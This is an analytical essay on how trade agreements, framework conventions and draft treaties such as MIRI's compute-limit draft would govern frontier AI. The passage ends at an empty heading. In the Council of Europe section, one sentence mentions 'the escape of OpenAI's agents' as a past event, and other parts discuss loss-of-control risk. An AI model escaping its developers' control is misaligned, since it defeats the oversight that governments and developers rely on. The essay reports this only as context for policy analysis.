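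The WTO Agreement on E-Commerce will take effect among the members that have accepted it once 45 have done so, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a press release from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) and its partners. The missing clauses could return, as the participants said in a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that they would discuss the omitted issues in future negotiations.

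### Discrimination and unnecessary restrictions

Under Article 19.4 of the USMCA, a party may not give a digital product from another party "less favorable treatment" than it gives to "other like digital products". A computer program counts as a digital product if a company produces it for commercial sale and can transmit it electronically, so a downloadable model would normally qualify. Even a neutrally worded compute threshold could breach this rule if only foreign models exceeded it.

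The dispute would then depend on what "like" means. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) identifies this as a difficult question for AI under WTO law too. WTO panels usually compare products by their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and consumers' tastes. Two chatbots might look alike to every customer even though only one could help someone make a weapon. A regulator could cite the WTO's 2001 asbestos ruling, in which the judges considered a health risk when deciding whether two building materials were alike.

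The TBT Agreement limits a state's requirements for goods even when they do not discriminate. Article 2.2 forbids requirements "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", such as national security or human health or safety. A panel must consider the risks of not meeting the objective. If a country let only its own laboratories test household robots that contain a frontier model, an exporting country could argue that accepting certificates from equally competent foreign laboratories would protect people just as well. As the complaining government, it would bear the burden of proving this under Article 2.2.

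### The general exceptions

A measure that breaks one of these rules may still be lawful. Article XX of the GATT, for goods, and Article XIV of the GATS, for services, permit measures necessary to protect public morals or human, animal or plant life or health. Article XIV also covers public order and measures needed to enforce laws on safety, privacy or fraud. Digital trade agreements often incorporate both sets of exceptions. A leaked 2024 draft of the WTO's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* did so, and the USMCA applies GATS exceptions to its digital chapter.

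*EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) explains how WTO judges interpret the difficult word "necessary". They weigh the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect it, and how much the measure restricts trade. They then compare the measure with any less restrictive alternative the government could reasonably have used. The government has to prove its defence, but the complaining side is expected to suggest the alternatives.

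The Appellate Body developed this test in *Korea–Beef* in December 2000. South Korea required most shops to sell either Korean or imported beef, but not both, so that butchers could not pass off cheap imports as expensive local meat. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. But Korea lost because it fought similar frauds with inspections, record-keeping and fines, and had not shown that these would fail for beef.

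In the American gambling case, the Appellate Body went further in the regulator's favour. A panel had said that the United States should have negotiated with Antigua before banning online betting, but the Appellate Body disagreed, because a government cannot rely on talks with an uncertain outcome as an alternative. It accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. This helps governments that regulate AI alone, because a complaining country could not defeat their rule simply by saying they should have waited for an international agreement.

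The United States still failed the last step, which is set by the opening paragraph of Article XIV, known to lawyers as the chapeau. It forbids governments from applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. The United States failed because an American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets that foreign companies could not. An AI safety rule could fail in the same way if it exempted a domestic developer.

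If a country requires a laboratory to test very large models for help with biological weapons before anyone sells access to them, the rule protects human life, an interest as important as any in WTO law. Members may also choose their own level of protection. It is harder to prove that the rule contributes to that protection, because the country would need evidence that its tests find dangerous models and that developers fix the problems found. The rule is easier to defend because it delays sales without banning them. An exporting country would probably suggest that developers test their own models and publish the results instead. The regulator could answer that companies have an interest in passing their own tests, but this answer would be weaker if the regulator accepted self-testing from domestic companies.

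### The EU AI Act under WTO law

Lawyers have applied these rules to the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Soprana's 2024 study focuses on the bans, such as those on social scoring and systems that exploit vulnerable groups. Soprana finds "potential for conflict" with both the TBT Agreement and the GATS, because the bans could restrict market access and discriminate between like goods or services. The study concludes that WTO members need to adapt the rules or clarify how they apply to AI, but that this is politically difficult.

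That finding concerns the risk of a dispute and does not mean that the Act is unlawful. Much would depend on commitments that governments made decades ago. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana, 2022), a doctoral thesis that examined the first draft of the Act, gives the example of AI systems that assess students. Italy fully opened its secondary education market to suppliers abroad, while Finland made no such commitment. The same EU rule could therefore put Italy in breach of the GATS but not Finland.

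Sekine is more confident, concluding that the Act can be assessed as consistent with WTO rules, assuming it does not discriminate. Its human oversight requirement for high-risk systems could count as a "technical standard" under Article VI of the GATS, which restricts unduly burdensome regulation of services, and keeping systems off the market could breach market access commitments. But the Act's aims, including health, safety and fundamental rights, fit within the exceptions in Article XIV. Because the Act can completely exclude a system that fails its requirements, the EU would need to show that the measure clearly contributes to those aims and that no milder alternative exists. Fang, in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, reaches a similar result for the Act's bans on certain practices, which may conflict with the GATS but could be excused in some circumstances.

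Soprana's thesis is less optimistic, predicting that governments may struggle to meet the chapeau's conditions. The disagreement matters for frontier AI because most companies above the Act's compute threshold are American. The EU could reply that the threshold applies equally to European developers, an argument that would be more convincing if the EU also enforced the rules equally.

### Are the exceptions too narrow?

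Critics object that a general exception protects a regulator only after an expensive legal argument. Bot Populi, a website critical of large technology companies, adds that a trade clause exempting a country's existing laws may leave unclear whether later laws are also exempt. This is a serious problem for AI because most countries have yet to write their main rules. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, observed that Canada was entering the USMCA review with no binding AI law to defend. In *The Code Canada Has Not Written*, the trade lawyer Barry Appleton recalls having argued that Canada should write its domestic rules before accepting trade commitments.

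The usual reply is that trade agreements already leave regulators room. In its submission to the USMCA review, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, told the US government that the agreement's digital rules were "sufficiently flexible" to allow changes in domestic law (CCIA 2025). For source code, the second paragraph of Article 19.16 allows a regulatory body to require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure.

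Public Citizen (2025) considers this much too narrow. It argues that a regulator must first open a case, often after the harm has occurred, and may be unable to find grounds for one without seeing the code. Policy Options likewise sees no general exception for routine oversight.

But the text leaves more room than that. An "inspection" or "examination" can take place without any prior harm, and a government laboratory that studies one named model before its release is arguably carrying out a specific examination. A standing duty on every developer to deposit its code with the regulator would be much harder to justify under this wording. Lawyers could reasonably argue either side about a licensing system that examines each model above a threshold. The text gives the least support for using outside auditors, because the company has to make its code available to "the regulatory body". A government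 that relies on private testers would have to bring them in as its agents.

Trade commitments can also affect a law without any dispute. While drafting the AI Act, the EU narrowed the access that authorities and outside auditors would have to source code because of a digital trade agreement, according to internal European Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. The press report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes the documents. This case is better evidence for the critics than a hypothetical one, although it shows that one provision was narrowed, not that a safety rule was removed.

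The final Act still allows some access. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems with partial information, notes that Article 74 gives market authorities the datasets behind a high-risk system and, in limited circumstances, its source code, but normally no way to test the model on new data. For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model itself, including its source code, to evaluate it. The access rules are therefore stronger for frontier models than for many less capable systems.

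### Trade pressure in 2025 and 2026

Governments can also press each other to drop rules that no panel has found unlawful. In June 2025 the United States broke off trade talks with Canada over a Canadian tax on large digital companies. Canada announced within days that it would rescind the tax, and its finance ministry said this was to advance the negotiations. The repeal became law on 26 March 2026, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a trade association's record of official statements.

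The wider dispute continued. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA in its current form, which leaves the agreement in force but starts annual reviews. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) notes that the three leaders can still agree to an extension at any time. In August Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended Canada's talks with Washington and said Canada would not compromise on protecting the French language and Canadian culture. Tariffs and import bans followed on both sides of the border.

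AI safety rules have so far been a small part of the official record. As of October 2026, ICPA had found no formal proposal on AI source code, model weights or access to training data in the USMCA talks. The American technology industry's main published complaints were about Canadian rules on streaming and payments for news, and Mexican rules on cloud services for banks. Warren and Schakowsky asked USTR whether officials had discussed source-code secrecy with technology companies, but their question does not show that such discussions took place.

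The agreements that Washington negotiated elsewhere also deal mostly with digital rules other than AI regulation. The United States and the European Union promised in their joint statement of August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, but the statement required no change to the AI Act. The reciprocal trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 comes closer to AI regulation, because Malaysia agreed not to make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary technology as a condition for doing business.

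American officials have nonetheless left themselves room to object to AI rules. In September 2026 USTR invited complaints about foreign trade barriers, including "restrictive technology requirements". Appleton reports in *The Rules Washington Is Writing* that USTR has also announced an investigation category for discrimination against American technology companies. Appleton also sees government evaluation of AI models as in tension with the USMCA.

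### Drafting that protects policy space

Negotiators can keep room for safety rules by excluding them from a trade agreement altogether. The leaked e-commerce draft did something close to this for privacy, providing that "nothing in this Agreement shall prevent a Party from adopting or maintaining measures" on personal data, subject to a condition about the country's own law. Under a similar sentence for frontier AI, a government would not have to prove that its test was necessary, but it could describe almost any barrier as AI safety. A compute threshold would help by limiting the carve-out to rules for models above a stated number of FLOP.

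A narrower option is to rewrite the source-code clauses in trade agreements. TACD, an alliance of European and American consumer groups, wants the EU to limit its source-code ban to forced technology transfers or to exempt measures on algorithmic accountability. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, proposes adding a right to audit to the USMCA. Warren and Schakowsky would delete the source-code protections that shield companies from regulators.

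Parties can also make an exception self-judging, so that each government decides for itself whether its measure is necessary. The model is the security exception, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". According to Soprana's thesis, a WTO panel in 2019 left the judgment of necessity largely to the state invoking that exception, and required only good faith and a plausible link between the measure and the interest. An exception for measures that a party "considers necessary" to prevent mass casualties from AI would give regulators much more certainty than Article XIV does, but exporters correspondingly less. Some governments would probably demand large concessions in return or refuse to accept it.

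An interpretive note changes less, because the parties keep the ordinary exception and agree in advance that certain measures satisfy it. In Annex 19-A of the USMCA, for example, the three countries agree that laws against online sex trafficking, including a named American statute, "are measures necessary to protect public morals". A note for frontier AI could state that testing models above 10^26 FLOP before release is necessary to protect human life. A panel could then not question whether the test is necessary, but it could still examine whether the government applied it fairly to foreign developers.

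Each of these devices works only in the agreement that contains it. A carve-out in the USMCA would not stop a complaint under the GATS, and WTO members would in practice need consensus to add one to the GATS. Interpretive notes can also favour companies over regulators. ICPA lists an AI-specific interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the USMCA review. Either could extend the existing secrecy rules to weights as easily as it could open weights to inspection.

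## What would a standalone framework convention on AI look like?

Governments can also put their AI commitments in a standalone agreement, where safety is the main purpose and needs no exception. They could negotiate one detailed treaty, for example on testing large models before release, or they could begin with a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, known as protocols.

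Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026. Two months earlier, the legal scholar Jianyun Huang had recommended the same form for a world AI organisation in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang's model is the IAEA, which can inspect nuclear sites. But the IAEA's statute took years to negotiate, and its members often deadlock. A convention followed by protocols would let states accept new duties as they came to agree on them. China had already founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states signed on to in July 2026, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. Its work is mainly to share technology and coordinate national strategies.

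### How the two steps work

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, examines whether a framework convention suits AI. Such a convention normally has at least three kinds of clause. The first sets objectives for the convention and everything that follows from it. The second contains broad commitments, such as a promise to take "measures" or "steps" towards those objectives. The third creates bodies to keep the process going, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where member governments meet regularly.

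The convention's broad commitments, however vague, bind the parties as soon as it enters into force. A protocol is a further treaty that each state has to ratify separately, and most protocols are open only to states that have joined the convention. Suppose an AI convention obliged its parties to take appropriate measures against catastrophic misuse, and a protocol then required them to license every training run above 10^26 FLOP. A state that joined only the convention could let its companies train without a licence, as long as it could point to another measure it considered appropriate.

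### Why ozone moved faster than climate

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to research and to "appropriate measures", but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. The convention entered into force in September 1988 and the protocol in January 1989.

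The UN climate convention of 1992 also began with soft commitments. Industrial countries agreed to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave them binding targets, but it did not enter into force until 2005, eleven years after the convention did, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in almost every state, but each sets its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes the delay in cutting emissions partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties.

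Since both treaties began with a vague convention, the two-step form cannot explain why one worked so much better. The problems were different. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were available or nearly available for many uses. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention. American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than it would lose by giving up CFCs. The protocol added pressure by restricting trade in CFCs with non-parties.

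Fossil fuels, by contrast, were used throughout the economy, and replacing them in the 1990s was expensive. A country that cut its emissions paid the full cost but shared the benefit with other countries, which encouraged free riding.

Frontier AI shares features with both ozone depletion and climate change. Its supply is concentrated, like that of CFCs, because few companies train the largest models and few countries make the chips. Demand is more like that for fossil fuels, because governments expect more capable AI to bring wealth and military strength, and it has no harmless substitute. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no single measurement has settled the question as the ozone hole did. An AI convention closely modelled on the ozone treaties could therefore still progress as slowly as the climate talks.

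### The hybrid proposal

Villalobos and Maas compare a framework convention with a piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate separate, detailed treaties on single issues. They worry that the piecemeal approach could divide states into two blocs. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with limits loose enough to protect their technical lead. China might then lead a group of developing countries into another treaty with strict rules on risk and strong duties to share AI's benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects in general terms. It would also assure smaller states of a place in later negotiations, because the leading governments could no longer choose new partners for each issue.

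Uncertainty is another argument for two steps. Governments do not yet know what future systems will be able to do or which safeguards will work, but if they wait to find out, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. A framework would let states set up the forum now and leave numerical thresholds for later.

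But delay is risky if the danger is close. Villalobos and Maas accept that AI's risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or the harm more difficult to repair, and that vague duties may therefore not be enough. They also report an objection from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück: states tend to choose a framework because they are deadlocked, and they will probably still be deadlocked when they try to negotiate the protocol. If she is right, states can agree on a framework mainly because it leaves out the issues that divide them.

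Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid. The convention would have a wide scope but would contain specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent, with detailed rules on moving waste across borders but liability left to a later protocol. In the AI convention, a new or existing institution would verify compliance immediately. If states refused a full verification system, the convention would include a basic one that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol.

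The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. And it could make access to markets, or to some of AI's benefits, depend on compliance. Villalobos and Maas say that a review by Hoffman and colleagues demonstrated that economic incentives make treaties more effective, but the review found only correlations.

The hybrid depends on how much states agree about. Villalobos and Maas point to 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view among governments and experts that some types of AI should be illegal. They suggest red lines that include a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over longer periods or are at risk of pursuing goals their developers never intended. But a government can vote for trustworthy AI and still want its companies to build agents that plan over many steps, because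 that is much of what makes agents useful. A more modest first duty could be for states to notify each other of serious AI incidents, as the United States and China have discussed doing.

### A convention with nine protocols

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has published a fuller plan. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention with three objectives and gives nine examples of protocols that could serve them.

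| Objective | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Realise and share AI's benefits | Access to safe AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods; fair distribution of productivity gains |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety (weaponisation and loss of control); concentration of power; AI super-persuasion; military use |
| Make inclusive decisions | Legitimate decision-making on future AI; global reflection on human-level and sentient AI |

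Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating the public safety protocol early, because the possible harm is so large and could come within a few years. They also expect states to agree more easily on avoiding catastrophe than on the other subjects. That is plausible for deliberate misuse, since no government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen. It is less obvious for loss of control, where a government may accept a small risk to stay ahead of a rival.

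The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Anyone developing or using a system with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards. Its conditions might include outside safety tests and enough security to keep hackers from stealing the model's weights. In the third tier, only a joint international laboratory could develop and run systems, so that companies and countries would not neglect safety in a race. Nobody could develop a system in the top tier until better safeguards had reduced its risk.

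In the plan proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a political council would decide how much risk to tolerate and a scientific commission would estimate how much a given system poses. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. As an example of a risk limit, they cite nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. Nuclear engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has similar data for a new kind of AI model, so at first the commission's estimates would rely heavily on expert opinion. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage. They would have regulators use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which would also give developers a reason to improve the science.

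This plan differs from the hybrid mainly in where it puts the safety duties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest it may be best to leave most institutions to the protocols so that the convention can be adopted quickly. A core group of states could adopt the safety protocol first, though it should eventually apply everywhere. Until then, a country could join the convention and share in AI's benefits without accepting any limit on its developers. The hybrid would require every party to accept at least some specific safety duties on joining, but states that dislike those duties might stay out.

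### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Its parties must make sure that activities throughout the life cycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must protect equality and privacy and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. They must also assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention contains no compute threshold or limit on training.

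Article 3 leaves out much of what a frontier AI treaty would need to cover. The convention excludes national defence, and a party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The escape of OpenAI's agents might fall under that exception, but an ordinary training run probably would not.

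The rule is looser for private companies than for public authorities. Each party must apply the convention's principles to its public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. It can do so by applying the same principles or by taking other appropriate measures, and must declare which it will do. Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act.

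*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, describes this as an opt-in, with companies excluded by default. The treaty text is somewhat stronger than that, because a party that did nothing about private companies would be in breach. But "other appropriate measures" is so broad that a government could probably comply with existing laws alone.

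### What the concessions bought

The rule on companies was a concession to the United States. As Hoxtell recounts, the European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a state opted out. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, since Congress had passed no general law on private ones. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. Many EU governments also preferred a text that more countries would join. The concession made little difference within the EU, because its companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

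The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted to include it, partly so that countries with poor human rights records, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act. Campaign groups objected to both outcomes. Companies sent far fewer people to the meetings after seeing the July 2023 working draft, presumably because little in it worried them.

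In return the convention gained a fairly wide range of signatures. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counts 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states, and five non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The Council of Europe says in a promotional leaflet that they include every member of the G7. That is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately. China and India have not signed.

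To enter into force, however, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed only the EU's, deposited on 15 May, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state. The convention also cannot enter into force until three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not have been in force in early December even if four more states had ratified immediately afterwards. Switzerland has been discussing ratification.

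Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation of why governments sign the convention but delay ratifying it. A government gains a reputation for supporting rights-based AI as soon as it signs. If it ratifies, it helps set up the Conference of the Parties, which would monitor the convention and could gradually build shared expectations about what it requires. Governments may be wary of losing some of their freedom to regulate as a result, especially while their competitors accept nothing similar. Parliamentary timetables and the need to prepare new laws also cause delays. The EU could move first because the AI Act had already made most of the legal changes needed.

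The concessions secured an American signature but so far not an American ratification, and the Trump administration has since rescinded the Biden executive order that matched the American negotiating position. None of the 15 European member states that signed has ratified either, even though the convention requires fairly little of them, which suggests that states won't necessarily ratify a weak treaty quickly. Still, two years is not long for a treaty, and the ozone convention took three and a half years to enter into force. A stricter text might have lost Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as well as the United States.

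Villalobos and Maas consider the convention's duties mostly redundant with existing international rules, and they note that it does little to address risks from advanced models. They add that a state that did not take part in the negotiations can join only if every party consents. The Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime has a similar rule, and India has declined to join that treaty partly because it had no say in the drafting. Since the AI convention gave up so much substance to attract members, it might have done better to make joining easier.

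### Would it be too slow, too vague or too empty?

Critics of the two-step method can also point to delays in biodiversity law. The Cartagena and Nagoya protocols entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the Convention on Biological Diversity. Frontier models change within months, so a safety protocol that took even five years might regulate systems no longer in use.

Supporters can reply that the steps can overlap. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year before the ozone convention entered into force, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt their convention and its first protocol as soon as possible. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications. The hybrid's list of compulsory negotiations would help too, but only to a degree, because states would have to negotiate by a certain date without having to agree.

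Vague duties can do harm, because some governments will do the minimum that the convention requires and present it as full compliance. Villalobos and Maas warn that a weak convention could also create an illusion of international regulation and crowd out better solutions. On the other hand, a general duty sets only a minimum, so ambitious governments can go further at home, and the conference of the parties can fill gaps that no other forum covers. This defence works well for problems that improve with gradual effort, but it is much less convincing for loss of control, where one lenient country could undo the others' work.

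The hardest problem is that major states may join the convention and then refuse the protocols. The United States has been a party to the climate convention since it began but never to Kyoto. If it did the same with a protocol on frontier training, the protocol would not cover most of the world's AI compute. The hybrid would prevent this for any state that joined, because it puts the central duties in the convention itself. Villalobos and Maas would also use access to markets and AI's benefits to persuade states to join, but a country that leads in AI needs other countries' models less and has more power to retaliate. A protocol among the remaining states could still set common tests and build an inspectorate, and the leading states could join later.

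### How optional protocols protect policy space

A framework convention lets a state decide which detailed duties to accept, whereas WTO members have to accept nearly all of its agreements as a package. Under the plan from Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a country with no frontier developers could join the protocols on access and benefit-sharing, and wait to see how the licensing system worked before accepting it. A country with strict rules on political manipulation could join the protocol on super-persuasion and keep its own approach to military AI. The general duties are also flexible, because a commitment to take appropriate measures allows for very different legal systems.

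A framework convention would partly address states' worries about trade commitments. Each new subject would need a new protocol and a new ratification, so states would not discover, as the United States did with online gambling, that an old commitment covered something they had never considered. But a state's existing trade agreements would still apply to its safety rules.

The choice also narrows over time. If the conference of the parties adopts guidance on what counts as an appropriate measure, a government that ignores it will have to explain itself at every meeting. Jimoh thinks this loss of control makes governments hesitate to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. Drafters could reassure them by stating that such guidance is not binding and that new duties need each state's consent, but this would make the guidance a weaker tool for updating the rules.

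Letting states choose freely among protocols would suit benefit-sharing better than safety. If a country stays out of a protocol on access to AI tools, its own citizens bear most of the loss, but staying out of a protocol on dangerous training runs puts everyone at risk. Drafters could therefore limit the choice. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for instance, requires each state to accept at least two of its protocols on joining. An AI convention could require the safety protocol and leave the others optional, so that states would keep their policy space on most subjects but not on the one where other countries have most to lose.

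## What would a treaty limiting frontier AI development contain?

A compulsory safety protocol and a separate treaty on frontier AI would both have to state what developers may train. Two existing drafts set very different rules. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would let companies keep building larger models unless examiners find that one poses an unacceptable risk. The draft that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban general-purpose training above a fixed amount of compute, however safe the model might be.

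A revised version of the MIRI draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. No complete new treaty text seems to have followed, and researchers in 2026 have mostly examined whether states could enforce such limits.

### Where earlier proposals agree and differ

Before writing their own treaty, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed others' proposals published since 2023. Most set a compute threshold. Models above it would usually need evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with weapons, and many proposals also require protection against model theft. The threshold would change over time. Under Miotti and Wasil's (2023) draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler, two specialists in compute regulation, suggest revising it every couple of months.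 Officials could also revise the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the Biden administration's order.

The proposals disagree most obviously about where to set the limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that give a threshold above which states would ban training. The lowest is MIRI's 10^24 FLOP and the highest is 10^27, a thousand times more. Some proposals would still let a joint international laboratory train models that companies may not, but Scholefield and colleagues make no such exception.

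A less visible disagreement is about who has to prove that a model is dangerous or safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a hard biology test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that could provide strong enough evidence of danger to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe, as companies in other high-risk industries do. They accept that nobody can yet fully show this, because developers cannot explain how their models reach conclusions.

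Some authors doubt that states will ratify any treaty soon and prefer non-binding standards. Others would rely on trade, through jurisdictional certification or the Secure Chips Agreement, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among proposals modelled on nuclear institutions.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Under this proposal, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to accept audits of the model, its security and the developer's own management. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan, would run the most sensitive tests at intervals during development. They could examine the model's internal workings as well as its responses to prompts.

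Accredited private firms could do the other two audits, one checking whether hackers could steal the model and the other whether the company has a sound safety culture. That term comes from the nuclear industry and means that an organisation puts protection ahead of other goals. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they use. Ideally the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models.

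The institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to count compute and revise both, so the proposal contains no figure in FLOP. This makes the treaty easy to update, but a parliament would vote on ratification without knowing how many of its country's companies the treaty would cover.

The condition in the treaty's name is a finding by the institutes that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. That finding triggers a pause, and the state must ensure that the model's development stops. But the provisions also state that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which is a different test. If examiners can neither show that a model is dangerous nor satisfy themselves that it is safe, training continues under the first test but stops under the second. Inconclusive results may be common, since the British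 institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institutes could ask for a safety case, a structured argument that risks stay below stated levels, but the treaty would need to set those levels or specify who sets them.

For security reasons, an institute may be able to inspect only the models built in its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. The United States and China would then each judge their own companies. Scholefield and colleagues consider both countries essential, although China had no official national institute when they wrote, and five Chinese institutions did similar work between them. A government that wants its companies to win has a motive to appoint lenient examiners. An international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest, but each state would remain responsible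 for ordering the pause.

### MIRI's limits in FLOP

MIRI's draft leaves much less to judgement. It sets three amounts of training compute, which the table converts into time on H100 chips. These times are for chips running at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format. More typical training would take two or three times as long.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
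|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | One week | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | Ten weeks | Under 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | Two years | 28 hours |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the draft, compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. A hobbyist would not reach even the lowest limit by accident. The draft sets a separate limit for existing models because companies have already released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them substantially.

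The ban is very strict by the standards of 2026. The largest training run for which Epoch AI, a research group, gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's limit. Even OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 20 times the limit. There are no good public figures for the newest models of 2026, but this draft would very probably ban training all of the leading ones. The 10^27 limit in two of the other proposals would have allowed Grok 4.

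MIRI deliberately set its training limit below the frontier. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so the limit leaves a margin for error and for better algorithms. A precedent from arms control is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### Monitored chips and restricted research

A limit on training only works if inspectors know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires each party to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a facility it has declared to a new international agency. Inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within, for example, 12 hours. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Anyone who wants to move AI chips has to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

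States would have 120 days to find and gather all these clusters. That looks unrealistic for the small ones, and MIRI expects, in an appendix to its draft, that registering 16-chip clusters will take until the second year.

Inspectors would check that the chips inside the declared sites run existing models and do not train forbidden ones. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

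The draft also restricts research into training methods that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the compute they need, ways of training across many scattered sites, and better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. The agency would sort this work into research that it monitors and research that no party may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a ban on more efficient chips would affect many more people, since the main hardware companies have around a million employees.

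### Who would decide

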